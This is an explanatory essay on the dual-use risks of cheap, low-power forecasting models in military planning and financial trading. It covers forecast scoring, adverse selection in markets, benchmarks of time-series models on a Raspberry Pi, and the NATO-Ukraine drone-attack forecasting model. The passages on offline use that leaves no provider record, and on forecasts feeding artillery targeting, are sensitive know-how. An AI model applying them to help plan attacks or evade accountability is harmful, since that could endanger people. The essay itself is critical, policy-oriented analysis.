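# Cheap, low-power forecasting models: dual-use risks in military planning and financial trading

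## How a forecast becomes a military or trading advantage

A forecasting model is a program that uses past observations to make a prediction, usually with a probability or a range attached. Electricity companies use such models to plan how much power to generate, shops use them to order stock, and factories use them to service machines before they break. The same kind of model can also predict tomorrow's drone attacks from past attacks, or tomorrow's share price from past prices. In these two settings, a good forecast harms someone else, either an enemy who hoped for surprise or the person on the other side of a trade. Some of these models now run on computers that cost about a hundred dollars, so governments and banks are not the only ones who can use them.

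### Time series and events

Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2025), in *Good intentions, unintended consequences*, define time series forecasting as the use of time-ordered data points to predict later values. A time series might hold hourly prices or daily attacks. Forecasters have long fitted a separate model to each kind of series, and many still do. Developers train a time-series foundation model once on many series, and it can then forecast a new one without further fitting. *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (2023) introduced an early example, Google's TimesFM, trained on roughly 100 billion time points. Its accuracy on unfamiliar series came close to that of models fitted to those series.

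An event forecaster is a language model that answers a question put in words, such as who will win the 2028 US presidential election. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses an older name for the task, judgmental forecasting. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used procedure in which the model writes search queries, retrieves news published before the date of the question, ranks the articles and then estimates a probability.

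Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked a commercial system of this kind, from the company FutureSearch, whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. It gave a probability of 7% after five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record at forecasting) gave 5 to 10%. Their agreement is little proof of accuracy, since nobody can check the answer before 2040, but the FutureSearch system was much cheaper and faster than a team of human superforecasters, which costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

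Forecasting models can be cheap in two ways. A time-series model can be cheap because it is small enough to run almost anywhere. An event forecaster is usually a set of prompts and tools built around one of the largest commercial models. Its user pays for each question and depends on a data centre, but the forecaster is still cheap compared with paying the people it replaces.

### Scoring a forecast

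The usual measure of accuracy for event forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If a forecaster gives 90% to an event that happens, and 70% and 20% to two events that do not, the squared differences are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, and the Brier score is their mean, 0.18.

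*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes the score as strictly proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and reports 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while reporting 100% would raise the expected score to 0.30.

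A good Brier score can hide overconfidence, so the same paper treats calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, separately. If a model gives 95% to each of a hundred events and 85 of them happen, its Brier score on those events is about 0.14. That is better than the 0.25 it would get by always forecasting 50%, but its probabilities are ten percentage points too high. A trader who relies on them and pays 90 for a contract that pays 100 if the event happens would expect to gain 5 on average, but would lose 5 on average instead.

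A forecast also needs to be compared with a simple alternative. If attacks fall on 5% of days, forecasting a 5% chance every morning earns a Brier score of 0.0475 without any knowledge of particular days. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) warns about this problem for lopsided outcomes in general. A skill score accounts for it by subtracting from one the ratio of the model's Brier score to that of a reference forecast. A model that scores 0.045 on those attacks has a skill score of about 5%, so it is only slightly better than the constant forecast.

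A reference forecast can be much harder to beat than a constant. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), the best language model alone scored 0.0946 on 4,974 questions (lower is better). An external forecast, recalibrated on earlier data, scored 0.0757, so the model's skill relative to it was about minus 25%. Adding language models' forecasts to the external one improved its score by less than 4%.

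For quantities, the naive forecast is often the last value repeated. Suppose 100 drones came last night, and the next three nights bring 120, 90 and 100. Forecasting each night's number as the previous night's gives errors of 20, 30 and 10, an average of 20. A model that predicts 110, 105 and 95 has errors of 10, 15 and 5, an average of 10, which is half the naive error. This comparison is needed to judge whether an average error of 10 drones is good.

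*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 announcement that the best AI systems had probably matched the best human forecasters on ForecastBench, its ongoing test. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives the scores on the test's index as 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

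People and bots competed in the same season of a contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points.

A model that matches superforecasters is still far from predicting perfectly. On the ForecastBench index, perfect forecasts score 100 and always forecasting 50% scores 50. Harford explains that a forecaster could earn 68.9 by putting 68.9% on the correct answer every time, which is equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.097.

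### Dual use and the sources of advantage

A dual-use technology serves harmless civilian purposes as well as military or abusive ones, and forecasting models are a strong example. *The Promise of Time-Series Foundation Models for Agricultural Forecasting* (2026) examines models that could help the US Department of Agriculture forecast farm prices. After a single download, these models need only past prices to produce a forecast in under a second. The paper also recommends them to commodity traders for the same reasons.

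*The GPT Dilemma* (2024) frames the difficulty as one of distinguishability: the more alike a model's civilian and military applications are, the harder they are to tell apart. One strategy it considers is to steer development so that models become less versatile in military use than in economic use. It is hard to see how this would work for a time-series model. Talukder, Yue and Gkioxari's *TOTEM* (2024), for example, presents a model that rescales any series and replaces short stretches of the curve with the nearest of 256 learned shapes. They trained it on electricity and road traffic data, among other things, and tested it on brain recordings and river flow. The input to such a model is a column of numbers, with no label to show whether they represent hospital admissions or missile launches.

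One side may have an advantage over its opponent because it has a better model, has better data or acts faster. How long the advantage lasts and who could take it away depend on which of these produced it.

A better model extracts more information from observations that both sides have. This is the least durable advantage where developers publish open weights, meaning model parameters that anyone may download, run and modify. Lee and colleagues concede that because financial markets are zero-sum, a superforecaster that everyone can use will not increase the number of people who make extra profits. General forecasting accuracy also does not reliably lead to profits. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) describes a comparison of 43 foundation models on 116,897 financial series, in which models that ranked high at general forecasting did not necessarily produce useful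 financial forecasts.

Better data can make the model almost irrelevant. A satellite photograph that competitors lack may be more useful than any refinement of the method, and someone who knows the date of a military operation can bet on it without a model. Speed matters when both sides would eventually reach the same conclusion. A trader who reaches it first buys before the price changes, and a commander who reaches it an hour earlier can still move a unit.

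A founder told Alexander that an AI forecaster had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market (an exchange for contracts that pay out if a stated event happens). Alexander believed the founder. But the return alone is not enough to tell which of these advantages earned the money, and anyone estimating what a copy of the same model would earn needs to know that.

A forecast is useful in war when it changes a decision. Suppose that moving an air-defence crew causes a loss of 10 units, an undefended hit causes a loss of 100, and a crew in the right place prevents the damage. Moving the crew reduces the expected loss whenever the chance of attack exceeds 10%. A forecast that raises the estimate from 20% to 60% has no value here, because the crew would have moved anyway. One that correctly raises it from 5% to 15% reduces the expected loss by 5 units. A small gain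 in accuracy near the threshold can therefore be more valuable than a large one elsewhere, and a model that is badly calibrated near the threshold can lead to harmful decisions even if its Brier score is good.

### Who pays for a better forecast

In economics, information asymmetry means that one party to a deal or conflict knows something relevant that the other does not. Adverse selection is the loss to people who unknowingly trade with someone better informed. A simple model of a market shows how large that loss is and who bears it.

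An asset will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. A dealer offers to buy it at one price and sell it at a higher one. A share m of the dealer's customers trade on a forecast that is right with probability q. The rest are equally likely to buy or sell, for other reasons such as needing cash. The dealer cannot tell which customers have the forecast.

If the asset is really worth 100, the next customer buys with probability mq + (1 − m)/2. If it is worth 0, the next customer buys with probability m(1 − q) + (1 − m)/2. These two probabilities add up to 1, and the two values were equally likely to begin with. By Bayes' rule, then, the chance that the asset is worth 100, given that a customer wants to buy, is mq + (1 − m)/2, which rearranges to 1/2 + m(2q − 1)/2. To break even the dealer must sell at 100 times that, or 50 + 50m(2q − 1). The same reasoning about customers who sell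 gives a buying price of 50 − 50m(2q − 1). The gap between the prices is the break-even spread:

spread = 100 × m × (2q − 1)

With one customer in ten holding the forecast (m = 0.1), the formula gives these results:

| Chance that the forecast is right (q) | Dealer buys at | Dealer sells at | Spread | Average gain of a forecast holder, per trade | Average loss of any other customer, per trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
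| 0.6 | 49 | 51 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 47 | 53 | 6 | 27 | 3 |
| 1.0 | 45 | 55 | 10 | 45 | 5 |

The forecast holder's profit comes from the other customers. At q = 0.6, the nine customers without the forecast lose 1 each, the tenth, who has it, gains 9, and the dealer breaks even. If the dealer does not suspect that anyone has a forecast and keeps buying and selling at 50, the dealer bears the loss instead, on average 1 per trade at q = 0.6 and 5 at q = 1.

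They lose money because the dealer lacks the forecast, not because the forecast is accurate. If the dealer has it too, the price moves to 60 or 40 and the spread closes, so publishing a forecast removes this particular harm.

The formula also leaves out how the forecast holders got their information, which is mainly what determines whether their trading is legal. Inside information is non-public information that would move a price and that its holder has a duty not to trade on. If an analyst who counts lorries from a public road and an executive who has read the unpublished accounts arrive at the same q, they take the same amount from other customers, but only the executive breaks the law by trading.

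*Can Language Models Identify Shadow Trading Targets?* (2026) examines shadow trading, which is using inside information about one company to trade the shares of an economically linked company. The paper tested whether a program could predict such links from companies' annual filings and found no overall association. It also says that trading on published filings would not be insider trading under any current theory of liability. On that view, using a better model or a faster computer to analyze public material is lawful research, however much it earns. Trading on data that nobody else has is also lawful, unless the trader has a duty regarding its use.

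### Who has raised the concern

Few forecasting researchers have written about military or financial misuse, and those who have were brief. Talukder and colleagues discuss misuse in a short paragraph at the end of the TOTEM paper, where they write that a model that forecasts share prices "could be exploited for insider trading or other illegal financial activities". They open the same statement by declaring that the work raises no immediate ethical concerns, and they answer the worry about misuse by noting that the paper concentrates on scientific domains. That is a weak reply for a model whose main claimed advantage is that it works in domains absent from its training. Insider trading is also a poor example, because a forecast computed from past prices is not inside information, and an insider who already knows tomorrow's announcement has little use for one.

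Rostami-Tabar and colleagues interviewed 21 experts for 40 to 65 minutes each and sorted the harms of forecasting into four types taken from a Microsoft framework: injury to body or mind, loss of money or of access to important services, breaches of human rights, and damage to society and democracy. They also classified harms by whether they were intended and whether the forecast was accurate. The category relevant here is intended harm from accurate forecasts. One interviewee said "you could imagine that other war parties" might use a forecast differently from its makers. In the paper's example, a hostile force could use a forecast of where displaced families will gather, made to direct aid, to choose where to attack. The paper also says an army could use forecasts to time strikes on an enemy's supply chain.

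These cases are imagined, and the experts came from fields such as supply chains, public health and humanitarian work. The paper's example of deliberate harm in finance is a forecaster who issues a false forecast to push up a share price before selling, which is a different wrong from trading on a true forecast that others lack.

One of the ten remedies the paper draws from its interviews is to control who may see a forecast. That is plainly right for the displaced families, but it would be harmful in the dealer's market, because restricting a forecast to a few people creates the spread. An access rule written for one setting may well do harm in the other.

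Lee and colleagues, who argue for training event forecasters on a massive scale, include a section on risks. It covers self-fulfilling forecasts, attempts to manipulate the forecasters, excessive trust in wrong answers, and bias, but has no heading for military use or insider trading. They discuss trading earlier, as a benefit, and argue that cheaper forecasting will make markets more liquid and prices more informative. The claim about prices seems right, because informed trades move prices towards the truth. But liquidity will improve only if the forecasts spread widely. While only a few traders have them, dealers have reason to widen their spreads, which makes trading more expensive for everyone else.

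Warnings from outside the forecasting field mostly concern other kinds of AI systems. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) anticipated states using predictive models for military purposes, but it was concerned with models powerful enough to supply weapon designs from hypothetical worlds. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argue that debate about dual use has focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and neglected military intelligence, surveillance and targeting. They write about commercial foundation models and the personal data in them, but their criticism applies at least as well to small forecasting models.

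Many papers that present new forecasting models do not raise the matter. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, uses a checklist to ask authors whether they discuss harmful effects on society. *SEMPO* (2025), which presents lightweight foundation models for time series, answers that there is no societal impact, as do *Dynamic Dual-Feedback Conformal Inference for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) and *Investigating the effects of the patch size in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026). *Paloma* (2026) says no significant negative impact is expected, and *MSAR* (2026) says there is "no direct path to negative societal impacts" from better accuracy on standard benchmarks.

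The checklist partly encourages such answers. Its guidance lists surveillance and security among the possible harms, but it also states that much research is expected to be foundational and that authors should point out harmful applications only where the path to them is direct. A forecasting model tested on electricity readings could easily be applied to a table of nightly drone attacks, but someone else would have to supply that table.

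## A forecasting model on a Raspberry Pi: cost, power and accuracy

Someone who already has a table of nightly attacks or hourly prices needs very little equipment to forecast from it. In *Time Series Foundation Models on the Edge*, Pichler, Podest and colleagues (2026) ran nine time-series foundation models, some of them versions of the same model, on four machines. One was a server with an Nvidia A40, a graphics processor (GPU) used for AI. The other three were edge devices, small computers that run a model where the data are produced instead of in a data centre, and none of them used a GPU. They were a Raspberry Pi 5, a bare circuit board popular with hobbyists and schools, and two industrial controllers of the kind that factories install beside their machines.

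Largely the same people ran the study and built TiRex-2, the model that came out best. They chose its competitors by a reasonable rule, taking the models on a public leaderboard that no other entry beat on both speed and accuracy, then adding older, smaller and larger versions. They also included TimesFM-2.5 because its developers had trained it on the longest histories. The timings look sound, but the study's ranking criteria are more open to question because they suit TiRex-2's design particularly well.

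### What the computer costs

The Pi in the study had 8 GB of memory. The list price of that version rose from $80 in November 2025 to $125 in February 2026 (Notebookcheck, 2026). In April the manufacturer, Raspberry Pi, added another $50 after the price of the memory chips rose sevenfold in a year. This brought the price to $175, not including a power supply or storage card.

The cheaper 2 GB version of the Pi might be enough for TiRex-2, though the study did not test it. TiRex-2 has 82.5 million parameters, takes up 0.32 GB and needed about 1.2 GB of memory on the Pi. The 2 GB version costs $77.50 (Upton, 2026, *Price increases for 2GB Raspberry Pi 4 and Raspberry Pi 5*). The largest of the nine models has 2.5 billion parameters, which take up 9.36 GB, and the 8 GB board could not load it. The 16 GB version would have room, but it now costs $385 (Upton, 2026, *Price rises for some 16GB Raspberry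 Pi products*).

### Why some models slow down

A forecast that someone acts on must be updated as observations arrive. Pichler and colleagues set three requirements for a model that does this continuously: it must stay accurate as the recorded history grows, produce each new forecast quickly enough to leave time to act, and not need ever more time and memory for each update as the history grows.

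The third requirement separates the models by design. All nine cut a series into patches, which in TiRex-2 are blocks of 32 observations. TiRex-2 is a recurrent model: it carries forward a state, a fixed quantity of numbers that summarises everything so far. When patch *k* arrives, the computer calculates

new state = F(old state, patch *k*)

and derives the forecast from the new state. It can then discard the patch. The state is as large after ten patches as after thirty thousand, so each update takes the same time and memory.

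Most of the other models use attention, the mechanism behind today's language models, which compares each patch with other patches to work out which parts of the history matter. Some of them compare a patch only with earlier ones, so the computer can cache its intermediate results for old patches and reuse them. Patch *k* still requires *k* comparisons, and the cache grows with each new patch. The Chronos models compare patches in both directions, so a new patch changes the results for all the old ones. The computer therefore can't reuse cached results and has to redo about *k*² comparisons.

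The study went up to 1,048,512 observations, or 32,766 patches of 32. At that length, a recurrent model updates its state once for the next patch, while attention with a cache makes about 33,000 comparisons in each layer. Two-way attention with patches of the same size would make more than a billion.

TiRex-2 took about 120 milliseconds per update on the Pi whether the history was short or a million observations long, and 14 milliseconds on the server. TimesFM-2.5's cache grew by about 6 GB per million observations, and the model ran out of memory on the Pi before it reached a million. Toto-2.0-22m, a small attention model, used 0.8 joules per update at full length with its cache and 991 joules without it. TiRex-2 used about half a joule.

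Constant-time updates matter more the faster the data arrive. A million observations take less than twelve days to collect at one per second, nearly two years at one per minute, and more than a century at one per hour. Constant-time updates are therefore valuable for a vibration sensor or a live market feed, but almost irrelevant to a daily count of attacks. Five and a half years of daily counts come to about 2,000 numbers, and the Pi can run TiRex-2 over 2,048 numbers from scratch in 0.28 seconds. Streaming would even be a handicap here, because TiRex-2 takes in new data one patch at a time, a limitation that Podest, Pichler and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *TiRex-2*. With one observation a day, it would update only once every 32 days.

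### How accurate the forecasts are

Pichler and colleagues tested accuracy on the ten tasks in the public benchmark fev-bench that have series of more than 50,000 observations. They compared each model with a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous cycle, such as the same hour yesterday. A skill score of 45 here means the model's error was 45% smaller than the naive forecast's. The error measure covers the whole predicted range, not just its midpoint.

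| Model | Parameters (millions) | Time on the Pi to process 2,048 observations (seconds) | Skill with the latest 2,048 observations | Skill with the full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex-2 | 82.5 | 0.28 | 45.6 | 45.3 |
| TiRex | 35 | 0.72 | 37.0 | −75.3 |
| Toto-2.0-22m | 22 | 0.14 | 36.3 | 27.2 |
| Toto-2.0-2.5B | 2,500 | does not fit | 38.0 | 35.3 |
| Toto-1.0 | 151 | 41.7 | 34.5 | incomplete |
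| TimesFM-2.5 | 200 | 1.44 | 31.7 | incomplete |
| Chronos-2 | 120 | 4.71 | 47.6 | −79.0 |
| Chronos-2-small | 28 | 0.83 | 45.3 | −108.5 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 205 | 0.66 | 34.8 | incomplete |

Toto-1.0 is slow because it draws 256 sample forecasts each time. The "incomplete" entries mark models that failed on some of the ten tasks, mostly for lack of memory.

No model's average score improved when it was given a longer history than it had been trained on, and several models' scores fell sharply. The score of TiRex-2, which was trained on stretches of up to 8,192 observations, stayed about the same, and on this basis the study concludes that it is the only model that meets all three requirements.

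But staying level also means that TiRex-2 gained nothing from the extra history. If no model benefits from old data, a user can keep only the latest 2,048 observations, which limits the time and memory that every model needs. Chronos-2 is then the most accurate of the nine. It takes 4.7 seconds per forecast on the Pi, 39 times as long as a TiRex-2 update. That is too slow for a sensor that needs several forecasts a second, but it makes no difference to someone who forecasts once an hour. The study makes this comparison in an appendix and notes that no shortened model is both faster and more accurate than TiRex-2. That is true, but a user whose data arrives slowly does not need both. The more important result for military and trading uses is that seven of the nine models produce a forecast on the Pi in under five seconds (third column of the table), and one of the smallest, Chronos-2-small,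 is within about two points of the best.

Scores vary a lot between tasks. With the full history, TiRex-2's skill score is 65.5 on German electricity prices and 12.5 on electricity demand in Texas. Five of the ten tasks cover electricity prices, each in a single market. The other five cover solar power, electricity demand, road traffic, transformer readings and weather, and none of the ten uses battlefield data.

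There is no trading test either. Electricity prices are real market prices, but forecasting them accurately does not guarantee a profit. Electricity prices also follow a strong daily pattern that share prices lack, so these scores are a poor guide to forecasting shares.

The tests used one series at a time. A forecast of drone attacks would probably also draw on the weather, recent launches and the calendar. TiRex-2 can combine series. It uses 38.4 million parameters to handle a single series and another 44.1 million to link several. When Podest and colleagues removed the component that links them, average skill on the whole benchmark fell by almost 10 points from 45.5, so a forecaster limited to one series may lose considerable skill. According to Pichler and colleagues, extra series multiply the work of each update by a constant factor, which a Pi could probably handle. A revised weather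 forecast is harder to handle, because the computer then has to recalculate everything that depended on the old one.

Neither paper tests what happens when the process behind the data changes. Podest and colleagues ran TiRex-2 over 32 million observations and found no loss of accuracy, but they had generated the data from a fixed rule. An army that notices its attacks are meeting prepared defences will change how it attacks.

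### What a battery can support

Pichler and colleagues measured the power used by the whole Pi board while it repeated the same update for about a minute, then multiplied the average by the time one update takes. Each TiRex-2 update used 0.49 to 0.58 joules, at just under 5 watts, compared with the A40's limit of 300 watts. Power entering through the Pi's USB-C socket was 11 to 18% higher than the board figure, so a battery would have to supply about 0.6 joules per update.

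A power bank rated at 20,000 milliampere-hours and 3.7 volts holds 74 watt-hours, or 266,400 joules. The study does not include a figure for the board's idle power. If the board draws 3 watts when idle and makes one update a minute, it uses about 180 joules a minute while waiting and 0.6 joules for the forecast. The battery would then last a little under 25 hours and support about 1,480 updates. If the board used no power between updates, the same battery would support 444,000.

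Switching the board off between forecasts extends battery life far more than choosing a more efficient model would. Suppose a timer starts the board once an hour, each start takes 30 seconds at 5 watts, and the board draws almost nothing while off. Each forecast then uses about 150 joules, nearly all of it for starting up, and the same battery lasts about 74 days. The idle and start-up figures are assumptions, so the durations are rough, but the forecast would account for a tiny part of the energy use under any realistic values.

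### Spiking networks

Researchers hope to reduce the energy used by the forecast itself with spiking neural networks. In an ordinary network, units pass on numbers of any size, and the computer multiplies each one by a weight. A unit in a spiking network adds up its inputs while part of the total leaks away, and passes on a 1 when the total crosses a threshold and a 0 otherwise. The computer can therefore add the weight for a 1 and skip it for a 0, which takes less energy than multiplying.

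*SpikeLite* (Hu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents a spiking forecaster with only 67,200 parameters. Hu and colleagues estimate that it uses 95.3 microjoules per forecast, against 3,289 for iTransformer, a conventional model. They counted each model's arithmetic operations, leaving out the final layer, and assigned each operation a standard energy value (4.6 picojoules for a multiplication with an addition, 0.9 for an addition alone). SpikeLite performs roughly 36 times fewer operations than iTransformer, by the paper's rounded counts, and its estimated energy is about 35 times lower, so almost all of the saving seems to come from doing less arithmetic, and the spikes may not be the main reason for it. On a set of eight exchange rates, SpikeLite's average squared error was 0.366, slightly worse than the 0.354 of DLinear, a very simple linear model.

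*SpikySpace* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) goes further and restricts some of the network's multipliers to powers of two, so that a chip can shift binary digits instead of multiplying. The paper reports that the network uses 78.9 times less energy than iTransformer, but this figure again compares the networks rather than complete devices.

The 5,000-fold gap between SpikeLite's 95 microjoules and TiRex-2's half a joule doesn't measure how much energy spiking saves. SpikeLite's figure is an estimate for the arithmetic in a small model trained separately on each dataset, while TiRex-2's is a measurement of a whole computer running a general-purpose model. On the Pi, the gain would be hard to notice, because even a forecast that used no energy would extend the battery's life by only about five minutes in the example with one update a minute. Spiking models could save a noticeable amount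 of energy on a specialised chip that also draws very little power when idle.

### Weather forecasts without a supercomputer

AI weather models have cut the time and energy needed for a much larger calculation, the global weather forecast. A conventional forecast simulates the physics of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, introduced in 2023, produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute on a single AI chip. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run its own AI model, AIFS, alongside its conventional one since February 2025, and says that an AIFS forecast takes about a thousandth of the energy. That comparison leaves out the energy used to prepare the starting point, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere that ECMWF's conventional system assembles from millions of observations. Anyone who downloads such a model needs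 a new starting point for every forecast. The forecasts are useful both to an air force deciding when its drones can fly and to an energy trader estimating tomorrow's wind power.

### Offline use leaves no provider's record

Pichler and colleagues ran all nine models from publicly released packages. Once a package and its parameters are on a computer, the user needs no account or internet connection. With an event forecaster built on a commercial language model, the company that runs the model receives every question, usually knows who is paying, and can close the account. If someone enters data on missile launches into TiRex-2 on a Pi, no company can see this or withdraw the model afterwards. The computer may keep a log, but its owner can delete it.

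Open weights, rather than low power, make it possible to run a forecasting model without leaving a log with a provider. A bank that runs the 2.5-billion-parameter model on its own server leaves no such log either. Low power lets a forecaster run in more places, such as a vehicle or a field position without internet access, and if the device does not transmit, an enemy has no radio link to jam or locate. Buying the hardware also does not reveal the buyer's purpose, because the board is cheap enough that a school might order the same one.

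Controlling who trains the models would be difficult too. Podest and colleagues trained TiRex-2 on two data-centre GPUs. *SEMPO* describes a model with 6.5 million parameters, trained on 83 million observations, about 1/1,200 of the number Google used for the first TimesFM. A university department could afford either training run, and both fall far below the compute thresholds in AI laws.

Outsiders can still observe some of what happens before and after a forecast. Forecasters have to get live prices, satellite images and attack reports from somewhere, and companies that sell data feeds know who their customers are, though not what they calculate. An exchange records the order when a trader acts on a forecast, but no outside body has a record that a model was involved when a commander moves a unit because of one.

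## The NATO-Ukraine model that forecasts drone attacks

In October 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry announced a model that forecasts where and when Russia will use drones near the front line. NATO and the Ukrainian armed forces built it together and call it Model No. 13. The ministry has disclosed the model's inputs and outputs, but not its accuracy.

### What Ukraine and NATO have disclosed

Allied Command Transformation (ACT), which prepares the alliance for future wars, did NATO's share of the work. The NATO-Ukraine Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre (JATEC), which opened in Poland in February 2025, supported the project. JATEC presented the model in Vilnius to about 30 NATO experts and Ukrainian military analysts, according to InternetUA's *Україна та НАТО створили ШІ-моделі для атак БпЛА та артилерії* (2026).

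The Ukrainian magazine Компьютерное Обозрение published the ministry's description of the model in *Україна і НАТО розробили АІ-моделі для прогнозування атак БпЛА* (2026). The model uses historical data, the weather and the current battlefield situation to forecast how intense drone use will be, in which areas and time windows, and with which types of drone. The developers have tested it on real data and refined it, and the ministry considers it ready for the armed forces' situational awareness systems, the software that shows commanders where friendly and enemy forces are.

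The ministry says the model determines all this "with high probability". Neither its statement nor the one from Ukraine's General Staff includes an accuracy figure, a comparison with a naive forecast, or the size of the areas and time windows. Without these, the phrase means very little, because a forecast as broad as "Russia will fly drones somewhere along the front tonight" is almost certain to be right.

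The model may end up in DELTA, Ukraine's battle management system, which combines reports from drones, cameras and soldiers and has more than 200,000 users. 24 Канал's *Україна залучить ШІ до прогнозування ударів російських дронів* (2026) describes this as a guess by journalists at Business Insider, and the ministry has not confirmed it. Unlike Model No. 13, which forecasts attacks, DELTA's existing AI module, Vezha, detects Russian vehicles already present in images and video.

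NATO Allied Command Transformation (ACT) has said publicly that another model, or possibly the same one under a different description, is going into DELTA. Its article *From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (2026) describes a model that Talia Beech, a technical adviser at ACT, first developed to study where endangered birds gather and how many there are. The model now analyses the density and direction of Russian military movements. The article gives no model number or accuracy figures, and it covers the movement of forces, not drone attacks in particular.

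In Vilnius, JATEC presented a second tool, Model No. 32, which plans artillery operations. It starts from the mission, the available weapons and ammunition, the firing positions and any constraints. It discards plans that are impossible because of supplies, ballistics or the area a shell would affect, then scores and ranks the rest. The ministry expects this to save officers from comparing plans by hand. Ukrainian units have a prototype to test, and more units may get it if the trials go well.

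An officer can check whether a gun is within range of a target, but a ranking depends on how the developers weighed speed, ammunition and risk. The ministry has not published those weights. Its description does not mention civilians, although the constraints could include them. The ministry also has not said whether forecasts from Model No. 13 will feed into Model No. 32. They could, because a forecast of where drones will appear also partly indicates where their operators are. If they did, a model built for defence would help to choose targets.

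### Who holds the data

Ukraine's main advantage in forecasting Russian drone attacks is probably its combat data. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA* that Germany will adapt the software for its own forces but will not get access to this data. Without it, DELTA would be a poor basis for such forecasts.

Sharing the data is also difficult. In February 2026, JATEC's programme director, Colonel Valerii Vyshnivskyi, told Ukrinform that Ukraine and NATO had no secure system for exchanging classified information, and that he expected a first version by the end of the year (*JATEC's innovative solutions are already instrumental in taking out Russian drones*, 2026). One way around the problem is to send the model to the data, which JATEC seems to have done in 2025. That year, Ukrainian forces received AI models, including some that forecast threats to critical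 infrastructure, to test on real data, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine (*The NATO–Ukraine Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre (JATEC)*).

Ukraine lets allied developers train AI on some of its battlefield data. A drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press, in *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, that security was the primary concern, because the images could reveal where units operate and what tactics they use. Forecasts are sensitive for a similar reason, since an enemy who obtained one would know where the defenders expected an attack and could infer which areas would be thinly defended. A leak becomes more likely as more of DELTA's 200,000 users can see the forecast.

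### From past counts to a forecast

The developers have not published their method, but the general approach is well known. An analyst divides the front into areas and the day into time windows, then counts past attacks in each area and window. The model learns what tends to come before a high count, such as attacks at the same hour on previous nights, activity in neighbouring areas or calm weather.

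A simple version multiplies an average by a factor for each condition. Suppose a sector has had an average of 2 attacks between 6 p.m. and midnight. On windy evenings it has had 40% as many as usual, and on evenings after heavy reconnaissance it has had 1.5 times as many. For a windy evening after heavy reconnaissance, the forecast is

2 × 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2 attacks

If attacks occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−1.2), or about 70%. Real attacks often come in groups, which makes evenings with no attacks and evenings with many both more likely than this formula predicts. A modern forecasting model learns such relationships from the data, so an analyst doesn't have to choose the factors. It can also make a separate forecast for each type of drone.

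The size of the areas strongly affects how useful the forecasts are. If 100 attacks a day are spread over 500 small areas and 24 hours, at least 11,900 of the 12,000 combinations of area and hour have no attack. A model that always forecasts "no attack" would be right at least 99% of the time and still be useless. Larger areas and longer windows produce steadier counts, but they are less help to a commander deciding where to send people.

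### Five teams and five sectors

An invented example shows how a forecast can help air defence. Five teams must protect five sectors, A to E, and cannot move during the night. Each team can engage up to 4 attacks. The forecast is for 10 attacks in A, 5 in B, 3 in C and 1 each in D and E.

With one team in each sector, the defenders meet 13 of the 20 attacks, or 65%: 4 in A, 4 in B, 3 in C, 1 in D and 1 in E. The teams in D and E are idle for most of the night while six attacks in A go unopposed. If the commander follows the forecast and puts three teams in A, one in B and one in C, and the forecast is right, they meet 10 + 4 + 3 = 17 attacks, or 85%. To do better with an even spread, the commander would need twice as many teams, two in each sector, which would meet 18 attacks.

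This is a strong argument for the model, because Ukraine has a long front and a limited number of crews, and a forecast costs almost nothing compared with five more teams. Its defence ministry is also working with the US software company Palantir to pool war data so that Ukraine can predict and shoot down air attacks more cheaply, as dev.ua reports in *Ukraine is creating a new air defense system with AI*. A forecast could also help medical teams. Vyshnivskyi told Ukrinform that evacuating the wounded safely from the front remains an unsolved problem because of the drones overhead. A reliable forecast of the quietest two hours of the night would be very useful to these teams, even if it did not improve interception.

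### When the attacker adapts

The gain in the example depends on the attacker repeating the old pattern. Suppose the attacker notices that sector A is well defended and switches to 7 attacks each in D and E, with 2 in each of the other sectors. The table compares three ways to place the teams.

| Teams in sectors A, B, C, D, E | Attacks met if the pattern holds | Attacks met if the attacker switches |
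|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 (even) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| 3, 1, 1, 0, 0 (by forecast) | 17 of 20 (85%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 (mixed) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

Following the forecast is now much worse than ignoring it. Moving one team from A to D loses one interception if the pattern holds and gains four if it does not. Of these three placements, following the forecast exactly is best on average only if the chance of a switch is below 20%. The mixed placement is best between 20% and about 43%, and the even spread is best above that.

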